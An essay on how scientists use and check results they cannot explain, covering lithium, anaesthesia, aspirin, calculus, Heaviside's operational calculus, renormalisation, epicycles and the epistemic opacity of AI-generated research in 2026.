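# Human Comprehension of Scientific Results and the Pace of Scientific Progress

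## What it means to use, check and explain a result

Scientific results sometimes come without an explanation, but scientists can still use them. Doctors prescribe some drugs even though nobody knows how they work, and computers now produce predictions by methods that nobody can follow and proofs that nobody has time to read. People disagree about whether science advances when it gains a result that no one understands, and about whether research can move faster than people can absorb its findings. Some accounts of a technological singularity, a supposed point beyond which earlier ways of predicting events fail, place that point where humans stop understanding the technology around them.

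These disputes involve three abilities that people often confuse: using a result, checking it and explaining it. Lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, shows that people can have some of these abilities without the others.

### A drug that works for unknown reasons

Lithium is the standard long-term treatment for bipolar disorder, an illness in which periods of mania and depression recur. The prescribing information on file with the FDA, the US drug regulator, has only one sentence on how lithium stabilizes mood, which is that the mechanism "is unknown". The same document includes evidence that the drug works. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 81 children and teenagers to lithium or a placebo for eight weeks. Scores on a standard scale of manic symptoms fell by 12.9 points on lithium and by 7.3 on placebo. The estimated difference was 5.5 points, with a wide margin of error because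 there were so few patients (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 10.5).

Psychiatrists can use lithium and check that it helps, but they cannot explain how it works. *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025) reviews decades of proposals, including effects on the movement of salts across cell membranes, signalling inside cells, the immune system and biological rhythms. One of the best-described targets is GSK-3β, an enzyme that lithium inhibits. But GSK-3β acts on more than a hundred other molecules, and Sakrajda and Rybakowski find it hard to say which of them matters most for the treatment.

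The gap affects treatment. About a third of patients respond very well to lithium and the rest partly or not at all, according to *Genome-wide methylation biomarkers and biological aging in patients with bipolar disorder*. Doctors cannot reliably tell in advance who will respond, as Toulany, Cunningham and Nunes (2025) point out in *Overlap and Divergence in Ketamine and Lithium Response in Bipolar Disorder*. Therapeutic and toxic levels are also close together. The FDA document puts the therapeutic range at 0.8 to 1.2 milliequivalents per litre of blood serum and the toxic range at 1.5 and above, and some patients show signs of poisoning at therapeutic levels. A good explanation might let a doctor pick out the likely responders before treatment starts, which a trial that compares group averages does not do.

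### How the three abilities combine

Using a result means acting on it or building on it, whether or not anyone knows why it holds. Checking it means establishing that it is correct, whether by experiment, replication, careful reading or machine. Explaining it means saying why it holds.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, note that a successful replication shows only that a result is robust. When a computer checks a proof, it confirms only the version of the statement that someone wrote for the computer, provided the checking program is sound. Checking a result also doesn't necessarily explain it. A mathematician who goes through a proof line by line may become certain that the theorem is true without understanding why.

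In the best case, scientists can use, check and explain a result. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure. The calculation produced alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ instead of the expected dense packing of ammonia molecules (NH₃). The researchers recognized a familiar process from acid-base chemistry, in which one molecule transfers a proton to another. Chemists now widely accept the structure, and they apply the general idea, spontaneous ionization under pressure, to other substances without running a simulation.

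People today can use lithium and check that it works, but they cannot explain why it does. Heidari and Mohseni call this kind of result a verified finding, a claim whose correctness researchers have checked by methods their field accepts. It becomes an understood finding when people in the field can also explain, defend and contest it.

People can also use a result before anyone can check or explain it. In 1886 the Danish physician Carl Lange proposed that an excess of uric acid caused periodic depression, and he recommended lithium carbonate to correct it. Randomized trials did not exist, so he had no good way to separate the drug's effect from ordinary recovery. His theory was also unproven. Sakrajda and Rybakowski cite a much later study in which patients with more lithium in their blood also had more uric acid, the reverse of what his theory suggests, though they think the role of uric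 acid still needs study. Unproven ideas about uric acid led both Lange and John Cade, the Australian psychiatrist who brought lithium into modern psychiatry in 1949, to a drug that later tests showed to be effective.

Chess is a more recent example. Jeannot (2026) observes in *The Industrialization of Research* that even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain why a chess program chooses one move over another, and that they trust the move because the program wins. A player who copies such a move has used it without checking or explaining it. The player is relying on the program's record in earlier games, which is evidence about the program and only indirectly about the move.

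### Understanding as something a person can do

Lange presumably felt that he understood why lithium worked. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought understanding was little more than such a feeling, a psychological by-product of science that philosophers could leave alone. Two later philosophers of science, Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, tied understanding to performance instead. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024), which de Regt co-wrote, sets out his criterion that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself.

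A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms without doing the exact calculation. For example, a chemist who understands spontaneous ionization can make a sensible guess about how another compound will behave under pressure before anyone runs a computer calculation. De Regt offers this as a sufficient but not necessary sign of intelligibility, and it best suits mathematical theories such as those of physics.

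Krenn and colleagues use the criterion to explain why an oracle that correctly predicted the outcome of every experiment would not give its owners understanding. They would have to go back to it for each new answer. Similarly, an imagined discovery of the best possible battery material could transform an industry, but chemists would not understand the material unless they could apply the underlying principles to other problems without a new computation.

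Barman and colleagues turn the idea into a scale with three kinds of question. A "what" question asks for information, such as the charge of the electron. A "why" question asks for an explanation. A "what if" question asks how things would differ if circumstances changed, and a good answer requires knowing where the explanation stops applying. They give several reasons for treating understanding as a skill rather than a special sort of knowledge: scientists learn from idealized models that are strictly false, standards of understanding differ between periods and disciplines, and a person can know many facts about something without knowing why it happens. Others hold that understanding depends on what goes on inside the mind, so a machine that does not work like a brain could not have it. Barman and colleagues reply that examiners also judge students by their answers, without inspecting their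 brains.

On this view, understanding comes in degrees that depend on the question asked. Psychiatrists can answer many "what if" questions about lithium in the blood. They know that the kidneys filter it out and reabsorb 80% of it, so they watch for rising levels when a patient has kidney disease and expect the body to clear the drug faster during pregnancy. But they cannot say what would happen to a patient's mood if lithium did not act on GSK-3β but kept its other effects. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) similarly distinguishes the understanding needed to use or design a device from scientific understanding of the phenomena behind it, with a different set of "what if" questions for each.

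Understanding a result, then, means being able to explain why it holds, predict what would change it, say where it would fail and extend it to new cases. Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding a little differently. Their first dimension, which they call comprehension in a narrower sense than usual, is the ability to explain a result's claims, assumptions, methods and limitations. The second, critical assessment, is the ability to challenge a claim and reject it if necessary. The third, capability retention, is a community's ability to keep using the relevant skills in the future without depending wholly on one particular AI system. A group of scientists could do well on de Regt's test this year and still be losing this third ability if its students no longer learned to do the work.

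### One person and a whole field

Few physicists can derive every result that their instruments rely on, and few researchers could compute by hand what their statistical software computes. If a result counted as understood only when one person understood everything behind it, modern science would have little understanding. Heidari and Mohseni therefore attribute understanding to the community. One member understands the instrument, another the statistics and a third the theory, and they can question one another.

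If a group can understand something that no member grasps any part of, the phrase "the group understands" means nothing. Heidari and Mohseni credit this warning to the philosopher Kenneth Boyd. To meet it, they require that human members hold the pieces between them, that the community as a whole be able to check and contest the result, and that teachers pass this ability on to newcomers, so an archive of correct findings would not be enough.

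Some philosophers see less of a difference between relying on a colleague and relying on a machine. They argue that scientists have always taken things on trust, and that it is enough to establish that the source is reliable. Heidari and Mohseni accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge. But they reply that when scientists rely on a human expert, someone in the community still understands the result, and others can question that person and hold them to account, whereas there is nobody to ask if no human understands a machine's output.

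### Epistemic opacity

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the output deserves belief. A process may therefore be opaque to a student but clear to the teacher, and it may become clear to the student later. Which elements count as relevant also varies from person to person, since one mathematician may need a step of a proof spelled out that another finds too trivial to mention.

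In the stronger notion, a process is essentially opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all its relevant elements. Humphreys argues that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because the machine performs so many operations so quickly that no person or team could in practice follow them. He distinguishes this from a large collaboration, where scientists divide the work and no single one understands everything, because parts of a simulation are out of reach for all of them.

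Essential opacity is a property of a process, and more than one process may lead to the same result. Humphreys allows that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now require a simulation, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. The simulation would still be impossible to follow, but nobody would need it to get the result.

Other philosophers have adjusted the definition. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys's account too narrow because a simulation's opacity involves more than having too many steps to check by hand. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, questions the tendency to blame opacity on people's shortcomings, such as missing technical skill or poor working practice, and argues that some cases in simulation and machine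 learning have other causes.

### Where the opacity comes from

With lithium, the unexplained part is in the thing being studied, the patient's brain. The trial itself is easy to understand. Researchers gave some patients the drug and others a placebo, and counted symptoms. This kind of gap in understanding is much older than computers. According to an essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), scholars for a very long time used the word "sympathy" for processes in nature and the mind whose beginning and end they could see but whose workings they could not.

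AlphaFold is a program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. A biologist can compare the predicted shape with a measured one, but cannot easily explain how the program got from the sequence to the shape, even if the protein itself is well understood. Krenn and colleagues called AlphaFold a black box in 2022 for this reason.

An argument can also be opaque because it is long, even if every step is plain. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any map, they used a computer to check more cases than a human could survey. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026 runs to 17 million lines of code. Reading faster would not necessarily help. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks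 every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have a huge amount of output and no obvious way to find turbulence or temperature in it. Finding them requires concepts that do not appear in the list of molecular positions.

These difficulties have different remedies. Explaining how lithium works requires more research on the brain, explaining AlphaFold's predictions requires some account of what happens inside the program, and understanding a very long proof requires a shorter one or the few ideas that organize it. The difficulties can also occur together. If an AI system proposed a drug and the drug worked, doctors might be unable to explain why the system chose it or how the drug worked.

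### AI in research in late 2026

In 2009 Humphreys distinguished hybrid science, which people carry out with machines, from fully automated science, and expected the hybrid kind in the near term. AI systems have since taken over a growing part of the work. Jeannot separates programs such as AlphaFold, which perform a task that humans have defined, from general-purpose systems that take an open problem and work out for themselves how to solve it. In February 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, in a few hours, a combinatorics problem he had been working on for several weeks. In May an internal model at OpenAI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. In October, as Heidari and Mohseni recount, OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer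 science, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI systems also generate hypotheses, run analyses and write papers, and through its Genesis Mission the US Department of Energy aims to double scientific productivity within ten years by using AI agents throughout the research cycle. Heidari and Mohseni warn that if such output grows faster than people can absorb it, the share of verified findings that anyone understands will fall.

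## Methods that worked before anyone could explain them

Long before computers existed, doctors, mathematicians and physicists relied on methods they could not explain. Some of these methods were explained a few decades later, others only after centuries. Until then, people needed other reasons to trust the methods.

### General anaesthesia

On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient, Gilbert Abbott, in front of physicians in Boston. According to Harvard Medicine Magazine's *What Happens to the Brain Under Anesthesia*, Abbott lay motionless within minutes, a surgeon removed a tumour from his neck, and Abbott said on waking that he had felt no pain.

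Surgeons could see that ether worked without a controlled trial. Patients normally screamed and struggled during surgery, so even one who lay still was strong evidence. Other surgeons could easily repeat the test, and Robert Liston had amputated a leg under ether in London by the end of 1846. But nobody could explain how inhaling a vapour made patients lose consciousness and later regain it.

A successful operation was also poor evidence about rare deaths. Surgeons took up chloroform in 1847, and in January 1848 a 15-year-old girl, Hannah Greener, died under it near Newcastle during an operation on a toenail. The London physician John Snow put her first in a list of fatal cases in *On the Administration of Chloroform* (1851). He blamed the habit of giving chloroform on a handkerchief instead of through an inhaler. Most of the early victims on his list had breathed it from a handkerchief,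 but he did not compare them with the patients who had done the same and survived. An 1869 article, *Death from Chloroform*, counts 188 recorded deaths, 24 of them in 1868, but does not give the number of operations, which a doctor would need to work out the risk.

Doctors also disagreed about whether chloroform killed by stopping the breathing or the heart, which mattered because the anaesthetist had to decide which to watch. In 1889 a commission in Hyderabad concluded from experiments on 141 dogs that chloroform could not kill as long as the breathing continued, according to *The Hyderabad Commission on the Action of Chloroform*. The 1893 editorial *Report of the Third Hyderabad Chloroform Commission* mentions competent experimenters who had obtained conflicting results. The commission was wrong, and in 1911, more than sixty years after Greener's death, Goodman Levy and Thomas Lewis showed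 in cats that even light chloroform could send the heart into fatal fibrillation.

The first successful theory of how anaesthetics work dates from around 1900. Hans Meyer and Charles Overton found that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs. This suggested that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of brain cells and disturbing them. The correlation was real, but *Are volatile anesthetics neuroprotective or neurotoxic?* lists findings the theory could not explain. Some anaesthetics come in two mirror-image forms that dissolve equally well but differ in strength. Other compounds resemble anaesthetics in structure and solubility but have no significant anaesthetic effect.

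Researchers turned from fats to proteins, especially the receptors for GABA, a chemical that quiets neurons. *From molecule to oblivion* credits a 1978 paper with persuading the field. Researchers have since identified one type of GABA receptor as the main target of the injected drugs propofol and etomidate, but *Serotonin and beyond* describes the action of inhaled anaesthetics as still not completely clear. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* finds it unclear which known molecular targets matter most in the operating theatre.

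Other researchers study whole circuits of neurons. Neuroscientists at Oxford compared six species, from humans to roundworms, and found that under anaesthesia the nervous system breaks into isolated fragments instead of switching off, as Gubailovsky reports in *Anaesthesia Has Been in Use for 180 Years, but Only Now Are We Beginning to Understand It*. Cockerill (2026) still says in *Your Brain Under Anesthesia Behaves Surprisingly Like a Worm's, Scientists Discover* that scientists do not fully understand how the drugs work. About 300 million patients a year receive them anyway, according to *Windows to Consciousness*.

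The research has exposed a weakness in the original test, since a patient who neither moves nor remembers anything may still have been conscious for part of the operation. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, explains that anaesthesia usually disrupts the coordination between neurons while many of them keep firing, and that ketamine in particular may leave a patient with vivid inner experiences. Kordas recommends a different monitoring method for each drug, which doctors in 1846 could not have designed.

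### Aspirin and the drugs with no known target

In 1763 the English clergyman Edward Stone reported that powdered willow bark had reduced fever in 50 patients. He had tried willow partly because it grows in damp places, where fevers were common, and he believed that remedies often lie close to the causes of disease. Like Carl Lange with lithium, he found a useful drug through a bad theory. Chemists later isolated the active ingredient, and Felix Hoffmann at Bayer made a pure sample of a related compound, acetylsalicylic acid, in August 1897. His colleague Heinrich Dreser found that it reduced fever, pain and inflammation in animals, and Bayer began selling it as aspirin in 1899, according to *Novel Applications of NSAIDs*.

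Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and a thermometer was enough to show that it lowered a fever, but nobody knew how it did so until 1971. That year the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin suppresses the body's production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. By then aspirin had long been a household medicine, as *Aspirin: The Mechanism of Action Revisited in the Context of Pregnancy Complications* notes. Chemists had also developed more drugs of the same kind without knowing how aspirin worked. *From NSAIDs to Glucocorticoids and Beyond* recounts that they used aspirin's effects as a model and introduced phenylbutazone in the 1940s, the fenamates in the 1950s and indomethacin in the 1960s.

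The lack of an explanation had more serious consequences for another use of aspirin. Lawrence Craven, an American doctor, suggested around 1950 that the drug might prevent heart attacks and strokes, and warned that it might also cause bleeding. Large trials came only later and multiplied after Vane's discovery, according to *Advances in Our Understanding of “Resistance” to Antiplatelet Agents*. In the late 1960s, researchers who measured how long patients bled concluded that aspirin had only a weak effect on platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot. *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* describes how biochemists then found that aspirin stops platelets from making thromboxane, a substance that promotes clotting. In the mid-1970s, Philip Majerus and colleagues radioactively labeled part of the aspirin molecule and traced it to the platelet enzyme that aspirin disables.

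The mechanism also explains why a small daily dose is enough. Aspirin disables the enzyme permanently, and platelets can't make more because they have no nucleus, so each platelet stays impaired for the rest of its life, which lasts about ten days. *Aspirin: Pharmacology and Clinical Applications* reports that drugs that act on platelets reduce non-fatal heart attacks and strokes by 25% to 30% among patients who already have cardiovascular disease. The same mechanism makes bleeding hard to avoid, because platelets also seal wounds.

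Many other drugs reached patients without an explanation of how they worked. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* points out that US regulators do not require a known mechanism if a drug is safe and has some effect. Its example is metformin, a common diabetes drug whose action remains unclear. In earlier surveys, 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target (the molecule in the body through which a drug works), and up to 18% had no well-defined mechanism.

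Closer checking reduced the first figure. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) began with 1,382 approved drugs in a standard database, of which 127 had no listed target. They excluded 49 of these for reasons such as being applied to the skin or not acting on a protein. For the other 78, they searched the literature and used a program to look for targets known to bind chemically similar molecules. Most of the targets had already been published. After these searches and an update of the database, only 13 drugs, about 1% of the total, lacked a sensible target. In a wider list of drugs approved anywhere in the world, the number without one fell from 352 to 44.

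Much of the apparent ignorance was therefore poor record-keeping, but some of the recorded knowledge was also wrong. Researchers had accepted that benzquinamide, an anti-nausea drug, acted on histamine and muscarinic receptors. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues tested this and found that the drug had no substantial effect on either but bound to other receptors. Knowing a drug's target also falls far short of explaining how the drug works, as the case of lithium shows.

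### Infinitesimals

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz developed calculus in the late seventeenth century. It gave mathematicians a few general rules for finding the slope of a curve at a point and the area under the curve. Earlier mathematicians had often needed a new argument for each curve. Leibniz's version used infinitesimals, quantities smaller than any ordinary positive number but not zero.

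Take the curve y = x². To find its slope at x, increase x by an infinitesimal amount dx and see how much y changes:

(x + dx)² − x² = 2x·dx + (dx)²

Dividing by dx gives 2x + dx. Dropping dx, which is negligible beside 2x, leaves a slope of 2x. At x = 3, the slope is 6.

In 1734 the philosopher and clergyman George Berkeley attacked this reasoning in *The Analyst*. Dividing by dx is valid only if dx is not zero, but then the answer should be 2x + dx. Dropping dx from the answer treats it as zero. Berkeley mocked such vanishing increments as "the ghosts of departed quantities". He did not deny that the answers were right, but suggested that two errors in the method cancelled each other. His own treatment of x² was circular, according to *Is mathematical history written by the victors?* (2013).

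Mathematicians had good reasons to carry on. The calculus agreed with results that the Greeks had proved by geometry, and it made predictions that astronomers could test. Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues used it to calculate how Jupiter and Saturn would delay Halley's comet, and in 1758 he predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun the following April. It did so in March, about a month early. Such successes could not tell anyone which manipulations of infinitely small or infinitely many quantities were safe, however. In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof that when infinitely many continuous functions add up to a finite sum at every point, the sum is also continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. Five years later Niels Henrik Abel pointed to an exception:

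sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

Every term is a smooth wave, but the sum is a straight line that jumps at regular intervals.

Nineteenth-century mathematicians, above all Karl Weierstrass, repaired calculus by removing infinitesimals from it. In their version, the increment is an ordinary number h that is never zero. The slope of y = x² between x and x + h is 2x + h, which differs from 2x by h. Any h smaller than one millionth keeps the error below one millionth, and the same method works for any other margin of error. Saying that the slope at x "is" 2x means only that the error can be kept within any such margin, so the definition doesn't require dividing by zero or discarding any terms. Similar definitions showed what had gone wrong with Cauchy's theorem, which needs the sum to approach its limit at a common rate across all points.

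The historian Judith Grabiner argues that no eighteenth-century mathematician answered Berkeley adequately because doing so required a subtle idea, that an equation about limits is shorthand for a series of inequalities. *A Burgessian critique of nominalistic tendencies in contemporary mathematics and its historiography* (2011) quotes her and objects to the usual picture of two centuries of progress towards Weierstrass. It argues that Cauchy could already have answered Berkeley while keeping infinitesimals.

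In 1966 the logician Abraham Robinson made infinitesimals rigorous by building a number system that contains them alongside the ordinary numbers. An earlier theorem by Jerzy Łoś guarantees that a large class of statements about ordinary numbers carries over to the larger system. *Leibniz's Infinitesimals* (2012) describes this as a mathematical version of a principle that guided Leibniz. In Robinson's system, the ratio used to find the derivative of x² is 2x + dx. The last step rounds this to the nearest ordinary number, 2x, so dx never has to be zero.

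*Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) argues that Leibniz meant something similar, since he worked with a relation of being infinitely close instead of strict equality, and that Berkeley overlooked this. That may clear Leibniz of contradiction, but no one in Berkeley's time could have proved that infinitesimals can exist without contradiction. Robinson needed twentieth-century logic to do so. The first full answer to Berkeley's objection came well over a century after he raised it, and Robinson's, the second, came after 232 years.

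### Heaviside's operational calculus

Oliver Heaviside was a self-taught English telegraph engineer who needed to know how currents behave just after someone closes a switch. Such problems lead to differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rate of change. In the 1880s and 1890s he solved them by writing p for the instruction "take the rate of change" and then doing algebra with p as if it were a number.

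Suppose that a current i starts at zero, and that after the switch closes its rate of change plus its value always equals 1. Heaviside would write this as

p·i + i = 1, so (1 + p)·i = 1, so i = 1/(1 + p)

He would then expand the fraction as in school algebra:

1/(1 + p) = 1/p − 1/p² + 1/p³ − …

If p means taking the rate of change, 1/p should mean the reverse, which is adding up over time from zero. Adding up the constant 1 gives t. Adding up again gives t²/2, and then t³/6. The current is therefore

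i = t − t²/2 + t³/6 − … = 1 − e⁻ᵗ

This is correct. It starts at zero, and its rate of change, e⁻ᵗ, plus its value makes 1.

That last step let Heaviside trust results from a method nobody had justified. Anyone could check his answer by substituting it into the original equation, without accepting the algebra that led to it. He regarded mathematics as partly an experimental science, and asked whether he should refuse his dinner because he did not fully understand digestion. Many mathematicians were unimpressed. The Royal Society printed two parts of his long paper on the subject in 1893 and rejected the third.

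They had a point, because the same fraction can also be expanded as 1 − p + p² − …, which looks just as legitimate. The rate of change of a constant is zero, so every term after the first vanishes and the answer is i = 1. The current approaches that value after a long time, but the answer is wrong at every earlier moment. Heaviside could choose between expansions from experience, but he could not give others a general rule for doing so.

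Thomas Bromwich justified much of the method in 1916, and by the 1930s engineers could replace it with the Laplace transform, which uses a definite integral to turn each function of time into a function of p. Under the transform, taking the rate of change becomes multiplying by p and subtracting the function's starting value. Heaviside's rule leaves out the subtraction because he assumed that everything starts from zero. The explanation revealed this hidden assumption and let engineers handle circuits that already carry a current when the switch closes. It took about 20 to 40 years, much less time than the explanation of infinitesimals.

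### Renormalisation

By the 1930s physicists had a quantum theory of electrons and light that gave good first approximations. When they tried to improve on these, they got infinity, because they were adding up contributions from processes at every energy, however high.

In the late 1940s Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, Julian Schwinger, Richard Feynman and Freeman Dyson worked out a systematic recipe for avoiding the infinities. A simplified calculation shows how it works. Suppose that the strength of a force at energy E is

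F(E) = g + c·g²·ln(Λ/E)

Here g is a number in the original equations, c is a known constant, and Λ (lambda) is an energy above which the physicist stops counting contributions. As Λ grows without limit, so does the answer. But nobody can measure g directly. What an experimenter can measure is the strength at some particular energy, say E₁. Subtracting the formula for E₁ from the formula for another energy E₂ gives

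F(E₂) = F(E₁) + c·g²·ln(E₁/E₂)

Λ has disappeared, and at this level of accuracy the physicist can also replace g² with the square of the measured strength. The prediction then contains only finite, measurable quantities. The actual recipe treats the electron's mass and charge the same way.

The evidence for the recipe was that its results matched measurements. Experiments in 1947 and 1948 showed that the electron's magnetism is about 0.119% stronger than the older theory predicted. Schwinger used the recipe to calculate a difference of 0.116%, which was within the experimental error. Theory and experiment now agree on the electron's magnetism to about one part in a trillion.

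Several of the physicists who knew the recipe best disliked it. Feynman called it hocus-pocus. Paul Dirac, who had founded the theory, complained that it neglected quantities because they were infinite and unwanted, whereas sensible mathematics neglects a quantity when it is small. The recipe also failed for some theories, including Enrico Fermi's successful account of radioactive beta decay, and physicists did not really know what such a failure meant. In the 1950s and 1960s, some doubted whether theories of this kind had a future.

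Kenneth Wilson gave an explanation in 1971, building on work by Leo Kadanoff and others. He lowered Λ in small steps and asked how the theory must change at each step to keep its low-energy predictions the same. He found that nearly all the effects of the high-energy processes could be absorbed into a few numbers, such as masses and charges. The remaining effects shrink rapidly as the energy of the experiment falls further below Λ. The infinities had come from assuming that the theory held at unlimited energies, which no experiment had supported.

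On this account, Fermi's theory was a good approximation at low energies but had to break down at higher ones, and physicists could estimate where. Wilson's method also explained why fluids near their critical point and magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism follow the same numerical laws. The details in which they differ become irrelevant at large scales. Physicists had used the recipe successfully for about 25 years, but it had given them no reason to expect this similarity.

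### Epicycles

In the second century, Ptolemy placed the Earth at rest near the centre of the planets' motions. In his model, each planet moved on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moved around a larger circle. With a few further adjustments, the model predicted the planets' positions in the sky, usually to within a few degrees, and astronomers used it for well over a thousand years.

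It worked because the two circles correspond to something real. The direction from the Earth to Mars depends on where Mars is as seen from the Sun and where the Sun is as seen from the Earth:

(Earth to Mars) = (Earth to Sun) + (Sun to Mars)

The apparent motion of an outer planet such as Mars combines two roughly circular motions, the planet's orbit around the Sun and the Earth's. Ptolemy's model represented the first with a large circle and the second with an epicycle, so it had nearly the right geometry for the planet's direction in the sky, even though it put the wrong body at the centre. The model didn't explain why every outer planet moved round its epicycle in step with the Sun. Astronomers could explain this once they treated the Earth as moving, because each epicycle reflected the Earth's own yearly orbit.

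The error was hard to detect by checking predictions of position, but easier to detect from other observations. Ptolemy's model of the Moon predicted its position well but implied that the Moon was nearly twice as far away at some times as at others. The Moon should then have looked about twice as wide at its closest as at its farthest, and anyone could see that it did not. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the Moon's, which would be impossible if Venus always stayed between the Earth and the Sun, as Ptolemy's followers supposed.

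The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* uses this history to argue that prediction is a poor substitute for understanding. It says that astronomers kept the old model accurate by adding epicycles, and that accuracy barely improved when Newton replaced it. Both claims are too simple. Historians have found little evidence that astronomers kept adding epicycles, and Johannes Kepler had already greatly improved accuracy with elliptical orbits, decades before Newton published his law of gravity in 1687. The essay is more accurate in saying that Newton's law gave a single explanation for orbits, falling apples and tides.

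A law like that also makes errors informative. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Someone working with epicycles could have adjusted the circles for Uranus and would have had no reason to look for another planet.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

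These histories don't show how far trial and error can go by itself. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this at a university laboratory in Lille. They gave students a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each, and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each weight could be set in 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. The wheel's speed depended on two things. A wheel with its weights near the axle is easier to spin, and a wheel that is heavier at the top and on the downhill side gets a better start. These advantages conflict, so the fastest wheel is a compromise between them.

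The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five attempts and saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, they had to predict which wheel was faster in each of ten pairs. The average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. The average test score barely changed, going from 4.60 to 4.47 out of 10.

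In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory, and the wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. Students whose theory covered only one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse, apparently because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

Other researchers doubted that understanding had really stood still. François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon noticed that one of the test's three possible answers, "no difference", was always wrong. Students who assumed that all three were equally common would have lost about a third of their marks. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes how the team rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer tests without that option and found that understanding did rise along with speed.

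Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 participants, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). Wheel speed had no clear relation to test scores, but it did correlate with the quality of the theories that participants wrote. They conclude that the test measures the wrong skill, because participants practise building wheels and then have to compare pictures of them. The anthropologist Olivier Morin made a related point to Scientific American in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*: the students in Lille did not move the weights at random, so they had some understanding, even if it was imperfect.

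In all three experiments, wheels improved down a chain of people who mostly lacked a full theory. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of this field, says that selectively copying successful solutions is enough for such progress. But copying was unusually easy in the laboratory, because the students got an exact speed within moments of each attempt and the track never changed. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* considers what happens when conditions change. People in several parts of the world process manioc, a root that can contain cyanide, by long traditional procedures whose purpose they often cannot state. If they had to use different materials or a different plant, they would not know which steps they could safely leave out.

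### How people checked these methods

The six methods differ in what their users could check.

| Method | What users could check | What the check missed | When an explanation came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia (1846) | Patients lay still and reported no pain | Rare deaths; hidden awareness | Partial, from the 1970s |
| Aspirin (1899) | Fever and pain went down | Strength of the effect on clotting | 1971 |
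| Infinitesimals (late 1600s) | Agreement with geometry and astronomy | Infinite sums that misbehave | 1800s, and again in 1966 |
| Heaviside's calculus (1880s) | Each answer fitted the original equation | Which expansion to use | 1916 to the 1930s |
| Renormalisation (1940s) | Agreement with precise measurements | Why some theories resisted it | 1971 |
| Epicycles (2nd century) | Planets appeared where predicted | Distances; what moves around what | 1543 to 1687 |

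People who used Heaviside's method were in the best position because they could check every answer and didn't have to trust the method. A mathematician who has a computer verify a finished proof is in a similar position. Users of the other methods mostly relied on past success, which is good evidence for new cases that resemble the old ones. But past success didn't help with questions it hadn't tested. Thousands of safe operations did not show doctors whether to watch a patient's heart or breathing, and centuries of good predictions of planetary positions did not reveal the distance to the Moon.

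Explanations helped most where a method could fail. Engineers learned from them when Heaviside's algebra needed an extra term, and mathematicians learned which infinite sums to distrust. Some explanations also led to new uses, as when biochemists worked out why a small dose of aspirin prevents clots. But an explanation needs checking as much as a method does. The theory that anaesthetics act on fats lasted for most of a century, and the accepted account of benzquinamide had apparently never been tested.

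Any list like this one is also biased toward successes. People remember ether and the calculus because they worked, while most of the unexplained methods that failed have been forgotten. Bloodletting is an exception. Doctors practised it for about two thousand years and believed they had seen it work, because many of their patients recovered. In 1835 the French physician Pierre Louis published figures for 77 pneumonia patients. Of those bled in the first four days of illness, 44% died, compared with 25% of those bled later. His groups were small and not random, but the results gave little support to a treatment that most of his colleagues considered essential. The evidence for ether was much stronger, because patients do not ordinarily sleep through an amputation.

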